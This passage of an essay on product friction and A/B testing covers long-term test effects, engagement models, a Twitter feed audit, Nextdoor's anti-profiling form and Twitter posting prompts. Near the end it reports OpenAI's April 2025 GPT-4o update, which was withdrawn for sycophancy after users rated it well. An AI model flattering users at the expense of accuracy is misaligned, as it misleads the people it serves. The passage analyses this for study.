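The result changes sign only if a and b have opposite signs and b is larger in magnitude. Workshop participants estimated h at about a month for the effect of ranking changes on a social network's daily users. At that rate, a one-week test would capture about 15% of the learned effect, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%.

A friction step might reduce visits by 1% immediately and eventually add 1.5% as people come to trust the product more. After two weeks the team would measure a loss of about 0.6%. The step would break even after seven weeks and eventually leave visits 0.5% higher. Sigerson and colleagues cite a survey of 13 organizations in which most tests lasted two weeks or less, so a typical team would have dropped the step long before it broke even.

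That example may overstate the case for friction, because test results seem to change sign rarely. Most of the workshop's participants didn't consider such reversals a common problem, and thought published accounts exaggerate them because they make good stories. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Kohavi and colleagues could not find a Microsoft test in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

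They also warn against hoping that users will get used to a feature. A negative effect often seems to shrink toward zero over the first few days, and the people who built the feature assume that users are adapting. In one of their examples, the same trend appeared in a test of two identical versions. The early results were noise, and they settled down as more data came in.

But the evidence that reversals are rare comes mostly from tests that companies allowed to continue. Teams tend to stop a test when the new version is clearly losing. Kohavi and colleagues recommend this because they see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that platforms therefore have less evidence about changes that start badly, and effective friction would be among them. The Netflix figure also looks less impressive if most changes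 do nothing useful. Only a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved what they were meant to improve, and a team that rejects a useless idea after two weeks will usually still reject it after two months.

The known reversals cluster in a few areas. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to how platforms judge content quality, games that take too much money from players, and some pricing tests. In the games, as with Google's ads, the company gains at first from something that users come to resent. Friction that eventually benefits the company would work the other way, with an early loss from something that users come to value. Users would need to notice the benefit as reliably as they notice a bad ad.

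Running a test for longer also has a statistical limit. Kohavi and colleagues found that for sessions per user the margin of error, as a percentage, hardly shrinks with time. It is proportional to

s / (m × √n)

where m is the average number of sessions, s is how much users differ from one another and n is the number of users. More users arrive as the test goes on, which helps, but s grows faster than m and cancels the benefit. Over 31 days the margin changed by less than 10%. The remedy is to put more users into the test each day.

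Song and colleagues deliberately worsened the search results on nearly every query for over six weeks, and the number of active days fell by only a third of one percent. They needed 2.2 million users to establish that. Detecting a tenth of that effect from a friction step with the same certainty would take about a hundred times as many users, or 220 million, so even a team willing to wait might never see the benefit.

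A long test can also mislead if it tracks only how much people use the product. Simionato, Wang and Tonon (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet still lose value because it drives some users away.

### Whether retention is enough

If long tests reward restraint, then Nick Turley's decision to put all 100 points on ChatGPT's long-term retention looks sensible. *SERM* (2026) describes a search test consistent with this, in which a new system judged whether results were relevant. Users changed their queries slightly less often, and 14-day retention rose by 0.04%. The gain is tiny and not far from what chance could produce, but it is in the direction the Bing researchers would expect.

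Retention can reflect habit as well as help, however, since someone who can't stop checking an app also counts as retained. The Pinterest counters brought people back for over a year, but that doesn't show they were glad to return. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who reported that their Facebook use was harming their lives and felt out of control received 27.4% more notifications than others and responded to a larger share of them. The differences between the groups were modest, and the notifications may not have caused the problem, since heavy use produces notifications as well as resulting from them.

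Companies can also raise retention directly. One workshop participant described a team that notices people active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and then sends everybody a notification every seven days. Seven-day retention rises, but it no longer predicts much about long-term use, because the notifications prompted the visits. Retention is a better guide when people return without prompting.

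A more basic limit is that retention depends on what users notice. Someone who searches for their email login and gets an encyclopedia article knows at once that the search went badly, and ads and pointless notifications are just as easy to recognize. But a chatbot's confident wrong answer may look just like a right one. The Connect Four players thought they did better in the version where they did worse, so there is no obvious reason they would have moved to the better version on their own.

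Ads, bad results and needless notifications are all friction that companies impose on their users. When Google and Facebook cut back, they made their products easier to use. These long tests therefore support removing useless friction more directly than adding useful friction, since none of them involved a step that made people stop and think.

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have a similar problem when developers change the model or its instructions, rather than a ranking system. Published tests of AI assistants tend to look at more immediate results. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes A/B tests of an assistant that suggests code as programmers type. The tests run for a fixed period, and the team tracks, among other results, how many suggestions programmers accept. A programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion adds to that number,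 so overreliance can make the assistant look better.

The Copilot team drew a new random sample of users for each test and did not directly compare the final version with the one it started from. If each update made programmers a little less careful, tests like these could miss it. Keeping some programmers on the original version for a year would give the team a better chance of detecting this, but would leave them with an outdated assistant.

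## Recommender feeds: what people click against what they say they want

A recommender feed is a stream of posts or videos that software picks for each user, mostly by predicting what that user will click, watch or reply to. Someone who gets bad search results usually notices and may go elsewhere, but people on a social media feed can notice that they are wasting their time and keep scrolling anyway. If they click on things they would rather not see, the software will show them more of the same.

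### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan modeled this problem mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). The platform in their model cares only about its users' happiness, but it can still make them worse off because it judges their happiness by how much they consume. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest emptying a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

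Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. Items arrive one at a time, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
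- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. The user then goes straight on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

On average the reflective side has had enough after 1/(1 − q) items, and the user gains v − W from each of them. The impulsive side may then keep the user scrolling for a further p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W and gives nothing in return. So the averages are

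session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness, the quality that makes people want to keep consuming, lengthens sessions but lowers users' welfare. Users know roughly how their visits turn out, and they stop visiting if the visits do them more harm than good.

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and suppose the platform tries more and more moreish content while everything else stays the same:

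| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | User quits | 0 |

Moving down this table, every A/B test shows longer sessions until the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always gives the user zero welfare.

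Moreish content may also be better. Suppose v rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1. Welfare now peaks when p is about 0.29, where sessions last 2.4 items and welfare is 4.2. Session length keeps rising until p is about 0.85, where sessions last 7.7 items and welfare is back to zero. A platform that raises p to increase engagement makes its users better off up to 0.29 and worse off beyond it, and session length doesn't reveal the change.

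Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse. People may watch more videos when each one gives them less of what they came for, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. Bing's bug increased searches in much the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. Engagement is a safe guide if nothing on the platform is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

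The model also shows a weakness of retention as a metric. At p = 0.75 the user has lost three quarters of the original welfare and still visits, because visiting remains slightly better than staying away. Real users differ in their alternatives, so some would quit sooner. Longer sessions from fewer people are therefore a warning sign for a platform.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to data. The model also assumes that people can tell what a visit is worth to them, which is more plausible when they read celebrity gossip than when they get a chatbot's advice about a lease.

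### Breaks and autoplay

The model applies directly to one kind of friction, the reminders to take a break that some apps let people add to their feeds. It treats a break as an item that has little value, doesn't tempt anyone to continue and doesn't satisfy anyone's wish for more. Mixing breaks into a feed averages their p, q and v with those of the other items.

Suppose one item in ten, at random, is a break with p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1. On the table's feed with p = 0.75, the average session, counting breaks, falls from 5 items to 4.3, and welfare rises from 1 to 1.7. On a feed with p = 0.1, the same breaks lower welfare from 3.9 to 3.7, because people there would mostly have stopped when they had had enough anyway, and the breaks waste their time.

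A team that tested the moreish feed without breaks would see sessions lengthen by about 16% and would probably remove the breaks. Autoplay has the opposite effect of a break because it starts the next video automatically, which gives users fewer chances to reflect on whether to keep watching.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could learn from how people react to breaks in their feeds. If many users leave right after a break, they were probably scrolling on impulse. If more and more people add breaks to their own feeds while engagement climbs, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off. A theoretical model can't establish that breaks are effective friction, but it does predict where they should help, and that would be fairly easy to test.

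### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter (now X) for a gap between what people engage with and what they want. They compared two ways of deciding what belongs in a feed, but did not test friction.

In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The ranking relied on predicted engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like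 each one.

The table shows the difference Twitter's ranking made compared with the latest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers normally vary, and a difference of around 0.2 usually counts as small.

| | Twitter's ranking against latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |
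| Author was angry, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author was angry, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Tweet was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |

People only slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose to those in a chronological feed, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Yet *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users whom Twitter had kept on a mostly chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. A team that looked only at usage would conclude that people strongly preferred the ranked feed.

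Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They took the roughly twenty tweets already collected for each person, scored them by the person's answer (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no"), and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

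People may see less disagreement when a feed follows what they say they want. A well-argued post from an opponent takes effort to read and may be worth it, but a reader can easily rate it as unwanted. Replacing clicks with ratings fixes one bias but may introduce another that also works against posts that make people think.

This drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties by putting less hostile tweets first, the feed had far less hostility toward the other side and did not show people more tweets from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study observed each of them at only one point in time.

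People may also reply to a tweet because they object to it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a possible loop on X in which Democratic users argue with posts that clash with their values, the ranking counts the replies as interest, and more such posts follow. The data fit this account, but the researchers say they have not tested the cause.

### What platforms know about quality scores and surveys

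Cunningham and colleagues wrote their review after a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They acknowledge that people get something from ranking by predicted engagement, and the workshop's participants agreed that it raises retention. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months.

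They also believed that platforms could raise retention further by adding other signals, such as quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it. When YouTube pushed down videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher after three months. Facebook switched off many of its quality scores for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. Both cases fit the pattern of early results that later change sign. However, they concern the quality of the content, and neither platform asked its users to do anything extra.

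The other signal is a survey about a single item, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. Since few people answer, engineers train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Answers also depend heavily on the wording, and people rarely rate an item below four out of five. Even so, when Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts in a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

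Surveys about the whole product are much less useful for deciding what to launch. When Facebook overhauled its feed in 2018 to favor interactions between people, the share of users who gave the highest satisfaction rating rose by just 0.5%. An internal document described such ratings as "too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Broader measures, such as well-being or political polarization, typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even in experiments that last months. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", because a team can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, and measure the reduction, much more easily than it can make teenagers happier.

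One of the review's findings is more closely related to friction. Participants said that actions that take effort, such as writing a long comment or reposting with a note, tend to predict retention better than a quick like. Making people write more might not bring them back, though, since keen users probably write long comments anyway.

The stronger evidence concerns settings. A 2021 internal Meta document, which Massachusetts later quoted in a lawsuit, compared two ways of letting users hide like counts on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on. Most platforms at the workshop said only a few percent of their users touch such controls. A company that offers a helpful pause as an optional setting can therefore expect few people to find it, and the low usage will look like a lack of demand.

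### Facebook gives up 50 million hours a day

In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that it had begun showing fewer viral videos and that its changes had cut time spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted to encourage connections between people rather than passive viewing, and that this would make the business stronger in the long run.

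Fifty million hours is about two minutes for each of 1.4 billion daily users. According to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), it was about 5% of total time, which implies that the average user had been spending around 43 minutes a day. Daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion in the same quarter, and revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier.

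Those figures show that a company can knowingly accept a large loss of engagement. They don't establish that the change was harmless, because Facebook was growing anyway. The chief executive, who controlled the company's goals, publicly backed the decision. An ordinary product team with a target for time spent would have struggled to launch the same change.

It is unclear whether users were better off. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the wider shift toward interactions between people. Cunningham and colleagues report that it found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group who had gone six months without it. Well-being is hard to move, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. Demoting videos changes what people see without adding a step or delay, so the episode is evidence about metrics but not about friction.

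### When satisfaction and watch time rise together

Recent tests have found that platforms can increase watch time by training their ranking on satisfaction, so engagement and satisfaction don't always conflict. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" and let them answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appeared at the bottom of the screen once someone had watched seven seconds or half of the video.

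The company showed the question on about 0.5% of video views, and people answered it less than 2% of the time, so it got an answer from fewer than one view in 10,000. Clicks and watch time are so much more plentiful that they would normally outweigh the answers in training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the questionnaire its own small part of the ranking model, and used it to shift the main ranking toward videos people said they were satisfied with.

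They ran an A/B test for seven days in two parts of the service:

| Change against the existing ranking | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which is good evidence that they don't always conflict. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, both improve when a platform finds better content. They conflict when the platform has run out of easy improvements and can lengthen sessions only by making its content harder to stop consuming.

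The result is less reassuring about what people want on reflection. Viewers answered while the video was still playing, and would probably have reported satisfaction even if they later regretted watching. Before the test, Li and colleagues had also checked that satisfied viewers were more active than usual on the videos they were asked about. They took this as a sign that the questionnaire worked, but it also means that the questionnaire measures something close to engagement.

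Other platforms report similar gains. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that survey-based ranking improves retention, but such evidence has since begun to appear. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes large A/B tests on a social media platform in which a survey-based signal raised engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on surveys about people's interests raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. All of these tests changed which items people saw, without adding friction.

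Behavior is also hard to interpret in AI products. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the usual results. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that a long visit to a page from the results used to suggest that the user was satisfied. When there is an AI summary, it may mean that the summary left out what the person needed or made them curious to read more. They train a model to tell these cases apart, using people's ratings of the summaries. Like other ratings, these don't reveal when a user believes a wrong summary.

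### Explanations on Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Netflix that tried to reduce friction. An AI model wrote short reasons for recommending a title, for example that a film was a funny holiday romance much like one the viewer had already seen. A second model checked each explanation against three essential criteria, sent failures back with the reason they failed for up to three more attempts, and dropped any that still failed.

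In a five-week test on tens of millions of people, Netflix compared members who saw the explanations in its mobile app with members who saw none. With explanations, viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both results were statistically significant. If 500 of every 1,000 sessions had ended with something playing, a 0.3% rise would make it 501.5. Kong and colleagues interpret the rise in these sessions as "reduced browse friction" and describe changes of this size as meaningful for a single feature.

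They may well be right that it helped. Scrolling through titles for twenty minutes rarely does anyone good, and a bad choice of film does little harm. But neither measure shows whether people chose better, and the paper doesn't report whether they finished what they started or were glad to have watched it. An explanation that made a dull film sound appealing would have raised both numbers. Netflix's checks on the text give some protection against that, because the company wanted explanations to be accurate as well as persuasive.

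If an explanation helped someone realize that a film wasn't for them and they then closed the app, the explanation would have been useful but would have lowered the count of successful sessions. In a test like this one, a sensible decision to watch nothing looks the same as a failure to find anything.

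## Prompts before posting: Nextdoor and Twitter

Social networks have sometimes added friction on purpose, usually a form or question that appears just before someone posts. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as a neighbor who might otherwise be mistaken for a burglar, so the person posting has little reason to like the extra step. Unlike the maker of a general chatbot, a social network can check whether the friction worked by reading the posts.

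### A form for reporting suspicious neighbors

Nextdoor is a social network for neighborhoods, which people join under their real names and addresses. In 2015 several news outlets reported that members were using its Crime and Safety section to warn each other about Black and Hispanic people who were doing harmless things, such as walking a dog. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Rolls Out Product Fix It Hopes Will Stem Racial Profiling* reports that an Oakland group called Neighbors for Racial Justice suggested replacing the blank text box with questions like those an emergency dispatcher asks.

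Nextdoor began testing new forms in April 2016 and introduced the final version in all of its 110,000 US neighborhoods that August. MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* and Inman's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* describe most of the steps:

1. The member says whether they are reporting a crime or suspicious activity.
2. The form asks them to consider whether what they saw would still be suspicious if they ignored the person's race.
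3. They describe what happened, and then the person's hair, clothes and shoes. They can add age, build and race.
4. If they mention race, they must give at least two other physical details.
5. Software checks the text for racial terms and for very short descriptions. If the post breaks the rules, the member can't publish it without revising it.

A Nextdoor user who writes that a dark-skinned man is breaking into a car, for example, has to add details such as a crew cut and blue jeans. Nirav Tolia, then Nextdoor's chief executive, said that when posting is very easy "people don't have to think" (Rodriguez, 2016, *Online neighbors forum alters rules to stop racial profiling*).

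Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* gives the fullest account of the test. Nextdoor tried six variations of the form in a group of neighborhoods, while a control group kept the old one. One only added the question about race, and others scanned the text and required more detail. The company then collected every published report that used one of several hundred terms for race. Reviewers from inside and outside the company rated each report from 1 (not profiling) to 4 (definitely profiling), without knowing which form the author had used.

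Nextdoor defined profiling for its reviewers as either a crime report that described the suspect too vaguely or a detailed description of someone who wasn't doing anything criminal.

Nextdoor reported 75% fewer profiling posts with the new form than with the old one. It also found that members abandoned 50% more reports before publishing them.

### How far to trust the 75%

Published figures for the reduction vary. The MPR News article, an NPR story from shortly before the national launch, put it at roughly 50%. Nextdoor (2016) says the 75% figure came from the most effective combination of forms in its test markets, so NPR may have had an earlier result or an average across several forms. The reporter may instead have confused the reduction with the 50% rise in abandoned reports. Tolia's successor, Sarah Friar, told Fortune (2021) that the reduction was almost 70%.

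Nextdoor (2023) later described a 75% decrease "on the app", but the figure came from the test. Even in the test, the true effect was probably somewhat smaller, because the best of six versions usually leads partly by chance.

The form and the evaluation also seem to have used the same list of racial terms. A member who replaced a listed word with a hint that wasn't on the list would have avoided both the form's requirements and the reviewers, and this would have counted as an improvement in the test.

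Members could also satisfy the form without thinking. The rule about two extra details fixes the first kind of profiling, the vague description, because anyone can add a hat and a pair of shoes, but it does nothing about the second kind. Inman recounts one of the posts that made the problem famous, a warning about "sketchy men" that described a thin young African American man in a black beanie, white T-shirt, dark pants, tan shoes and gold chain. He was a guest who had trouble finding a party. The post was so detailed that it would have passed the blocking rule. Only the question about race might have stopped it, and a member could ignore that. The 75% covers both kinds of profiling, so it doesn't show how many people reconsidered what they had seen.

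The extra details were useful whether or not the person posting stopped to think. A police lieutenant in Oakland told NPR that he would much rather know that a robber had red shoelaces than know only the robber's sex and race. A more specific description also casts suspicion on fewer innocent people.

### The reports that members abandoned

The company's own figures suggest that most of the people who gave up probably hadn't been about to post something racially offensive, although Splinter describes an assumption that they had. Tolia told McGirt (2016), in *How This Social Network Got Users to Curb Racist Posts*, that profiling posts were "less than 1% of 1%" of all posts, or fewer than one in 10,000. The Daily Dot's *Nextdoor has a racism problem* reports that about 20% of posts were in the Crime and Safety section. Even if every profiling post was in that section, profiling posts made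 up at most one in 2,000 of its posts, and a 75% cut would remove fewer than four of every 10,000.

Nextdoor didn't say what share of reports members abandoned before the change. If it was 5%, a 50% rise would mean another 250 abandoned reports in every 10,000, more than 60 for each profiling post prevented. Profiling could account for at least half of the extra abandoned reports only if members had abandoned fewer than about one report in 670 under the old form, which is hard to believe.

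Some of the abandoned reports were probably trivial, and some were probably useful warnings that people didn't bother to finish. Tolia's figure may also be too low, since many profiling posts could have gone unnoticed. Still, the form mainly burdened people who weren't profiling anyone. That may have been justified, because a false report can bring the police to an innocent person's door, but the test didn't measure the value of the lost reports.

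### Why Nextdoor launched it anyway

Under a launch rule based on the number of posts, Nextdoor would have rejected the form. It launched the form because it also measured an outcome, the number of profiling posts, and because Tolia accepted the drop in activity. He told BuzzFeed News that there was a "business cost to doing this" and that quality mattered more than quantity. The requirement caused a heated debate inside the company, and some engineers wanted the form to suggest a better description without requiring one.

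Outside pressure mattered at least as much. Oakland's vice mayor, Annie Campbell Washington, had encouraged city departments to stop using Nextdoor until it dealt with profiling, and another council member threatened to ban city employees from posting there. Nextdoor had more than 1,600 public agencies as partners, and members valued hearing from them. Losing them would also have hurt the business, and an A/B test of the form could not have measured that harm. Campbell Washington told NPR that the staff involved were unwilling to change the product fundamentally until Tolia stepped in.

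Nextdoor probably would not have found the problem from its metrics, because such posts made up less than one in 10,000 and hardly affected any average. Tolia said he had never seen one in his own neighborhood. People who had been the subject of these posts, or knew someone who had, told the company about them. They also did some of the design work without pay. Audrey Williams, a founding member of Neighbors for Racial Justice, told BuzzFeed News that the unpaid advice had begun "to feel a bit like exploitation".

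Profiling did not disappear from Nextdoor. According to the company's *California Terms of Service Report* (2024), 20,693 items were flagged as racial profiling worldwide in the last three months of 2023, and Nextdoor acted on 14,795 of them. Without the total number of posts, we can't tell from these figures whether the form was still working. The form also covers only new crime reports, while comments made up more than half of the items Nextdoor acted on in the wider category of hate speech and racism.

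The form may still exist, since an undated Nextdoor guide describes a posting process that requires several details about a person. However, the company rebuilt its product in 2025 around a feed that includes news and alerts, and its announcement of that year's transparency report (Nextdoor, 2026) mentions a newer prompt about unkind language but not the form.

### Adding a comment before retweeting

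In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Twitter began inviting people who pressed the button to retweet someone else's post to add a comment of their own, which would make it a quote tweet. They could still send a plain retweet. Twitter hoped that the extra moment would make people consider what they were spreading.

Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reports that retweets fell by 23%, quote tweets rose by 26%, and the two together fell by 20%. The figures are consistent if plain retweets made up about 94% of sharing before the change. For every 1,000 posts that people had shared before, that gives:

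| | Before | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retweets | 939 | 723 |
| Quote tweets | 61 | 77 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

Retweets fell by about 216 and quote tweets rose by 16. Twitter found that 45% of the additional quote tweets were a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. The 70% presumably includes the 45%, although Milot, in PCMag, treats them as separate groups, which would total 115%. So of the 16 additional quote tweets, about seven were one word long and about five had 25 characters or more.

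People complied with this friction but did not think about it. Most of those who entered a comment when prompted typed as little as they could, much like the participant in Chen and Gero's study who typed repeated letters.

Twitter compared sharing before and after the change, so unusual behavior around the election could have affected the numbers. *A big data analysis of the adoption of quoting encouragement policy* (2024), an independent analysis of 304 million tweets, also found that retweeting dropped significantly during the policy and quoting rose modestly. Both changes quickly reversed afterwards, which makes it more likely that the prompt was responsible.

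Twitter changed its mind about the prompt within weeks. In November it said the change had slowed the spread of misleading information, simply because people were sharing less of everything. On December 16 it brought back the ordinary retweet, saying the prompt hadn't increased context. The prompt had also reduced sharing by a fifth, which would have been a reason to drop it even if the comments had been thoughtful. It's unclear which of the two reasons decided the matter.

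Comment length was also a poor test of whether people had thought. Someone who paused, decided that a post was dubious and closed the window would have written nothing. The 216 missing retweets include those of people who did this and those of people who gave up because the extra tap was annoying. Twitter could have separated the two groups by checking whether sharing fell more for misleading posts than for accurate ones, but its statement includes no such comparison.

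Another of Twitter's election measures is a clearer example of a company giving up a benefit it had measured. Twitter required its staff to add a description or an article to a trending topic before the topic could appear in people's personalized lists. This added a step for staff rather than users. User reports about trends fell significantly, but Twitter ended the requirement because it limited the number and range of trends shown.

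Twitter also asked people to read an article before sharing a link to it, as Input's *Twitter says recent product changes slowed spread of election misinformation* describes. This prompt gives people something useful to do during the pause, and Twitter can record whether they open the link. But a hurried user could open the article and come straight back without reading it, much as others typed one word to get past the quote prompt. It is unclear whether X still shows the article prompt.

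### Reconsidering an offensive reply

The best evidence on prompts before posting comes from *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), which reports a randomized test of another Twitter feature. When someone tried to send an English-language reply that an algorithm judged offensive, Twitter showed them the text again and asked whether they wanted to review it, with buttons to edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. Before the test, human annotators had judged 95% of a sample of the replies it flagged to be toxic, so the prompt rarely interrupted people who had written something harmless.

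The test ran for six weeks from February 2021 and included 219,052 users who wrote at least one such reply. Half of them, chosen at random, got the prompt up to twice a day, and the other half never saw it. The researchers also compared the text before and after editing for 100 replies, which makes it possible to split the edits into two groups:

| Result of a prompt | Share |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 69% |
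| Deleted | 9% |
| Edited and less offensive | about 8% |
| Edited but no less offensive | about 14% |

Only about one prompt in six led to a deletion or a milder reply. Of the edited replies, 23% had no real change, 18% had a swear word disguised with asterisks or something similar, and 3% had become more offensive.

Nextdoor's reminder about unkind language, introduced in 2019, works in much the same way. Nextdoor's *Transparency Report 2023* (2023) says that people who got the reminder in 2022 edited or withheld their post 36% of the time. The equivalent figure for Twitter is 31%, but nearly half of that is edits that didn't improve the post. If Nextdoor's members edited in the same way, the 36% figure considerably overstates the benefit.

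Even so, Twitter's prompt reduced offensive replies overall. People eligible to see it sent an average of 5.80 over the six weeks, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The total number of replies was 1.3% higher, which could be chance, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 1%.

The prompt seems to have changed later behavior as well. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people went on to write a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Katsaros and colleagues give 20% for the fifth in their discussion, but the counts in their table, 8,232 people against 9,450, work out to 12.9%.

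Some people may have begun to reconsider before they saw the prompt, but others may have learned to write around it. The algorithm that triggered the prompt also counted the offensive replies, so it would have missed any with swear words disguised well enough to avoid the prompt. Two other measurements suggest that evasion doesn't explain all of the improvement. Annotators who saw only the edited replies judged 34% of them not toxic, compared with 5% in an earlier sample of unedited replies. The share of offensive answers that people received also fell, from 3.1% to 2.9%. The change is small, but the people who wrote those answers weren't in the experiment and had no reason to evade the algorithm.

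When first prompted, 11% of people deleted their reply, and the share who deleted or edited fell with each further prompt. Frequent offenders reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else, so the decline came from people getting used to the prompts. Single-session laboratory studies could not have detected this decline.

The prompt was partly meant to save people from regret, so Katsaros and colleagues expected prompted users to delete fewer tweets after posting them. They found no sign of this, as both groups deleted about 18 tweets per person. But the test could hardly have detected a difference, because avoiding 0.4 offensive replies per person would barely change that number even if people regretted every one.

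All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study. They still reported that deletions didn't change and that some edits had no effect. It is unclear whether X still shows the prompt.

### Who paid for the pause

Nobody directly measured whether these prompts made people think, but the cases suggest that many people will satisfy a prompt with a few keystrokes if they can. The prompt's value then depends on whether what they type is useful. Two extra details about a suspect help the neighbors even if the person posting typed them without reflecting, whereas a one-word comment on a retweet helps nobody. Designers who can't count on people thinking can at least ask for information that someone else needs.

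The prompts also differed in how many people they slowed. Nextdoor's form slowed everyone who reported a crime, and Twitter's quote prompt slowed everyone who retweeted. Activity fell sharply in both cases. Nextdoor's chief executive had to accept the loss, and Twitter's lasted about two months. The offensive-reply prompt appeared about twice per person in six weeks, during which the average user wrote about 200 replies, and almost everyone who saw it had written something that other people would find toxic.

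That is an exception to the first premise of the selection argument, that a product's metrics record the losses friction causes. A product test would have recorded no loss from this prompt, so a guardrail on activity would not have blocked it. But a team that launched only changes that increased activity would have rejected it, because total replies didn't rise significantly either. The only large, clear improvement was a drop in offensive replies, which Twitter could see because it had decided to count them.

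## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval ratings against disagreement

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Unlike Twitter, which had a count of offensive replies, OpenAI had no count of flattery. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, so the company launched it. A few days later it withdrew the update for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

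### Disagreement as friction

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister often hopes to hear that they were right. If the chatbot asks how the sister saw it, they have to stop and think, and may end up writing an awkward apology. The question adds friction, and people may resent it just as they resent forms and pop-ups.

A slower interface is only partly comparable to a chatbot that disagrees, though. The wait design in the meal experiment showed everyone the same suggestion 30 seconds later, but the chatbot gives a different answer, which can be wrong. If the user was right about the quarrel, the objection is bad advice and deserves a thumbs-down, so constant disagreement would be no more useful than constant agreement.

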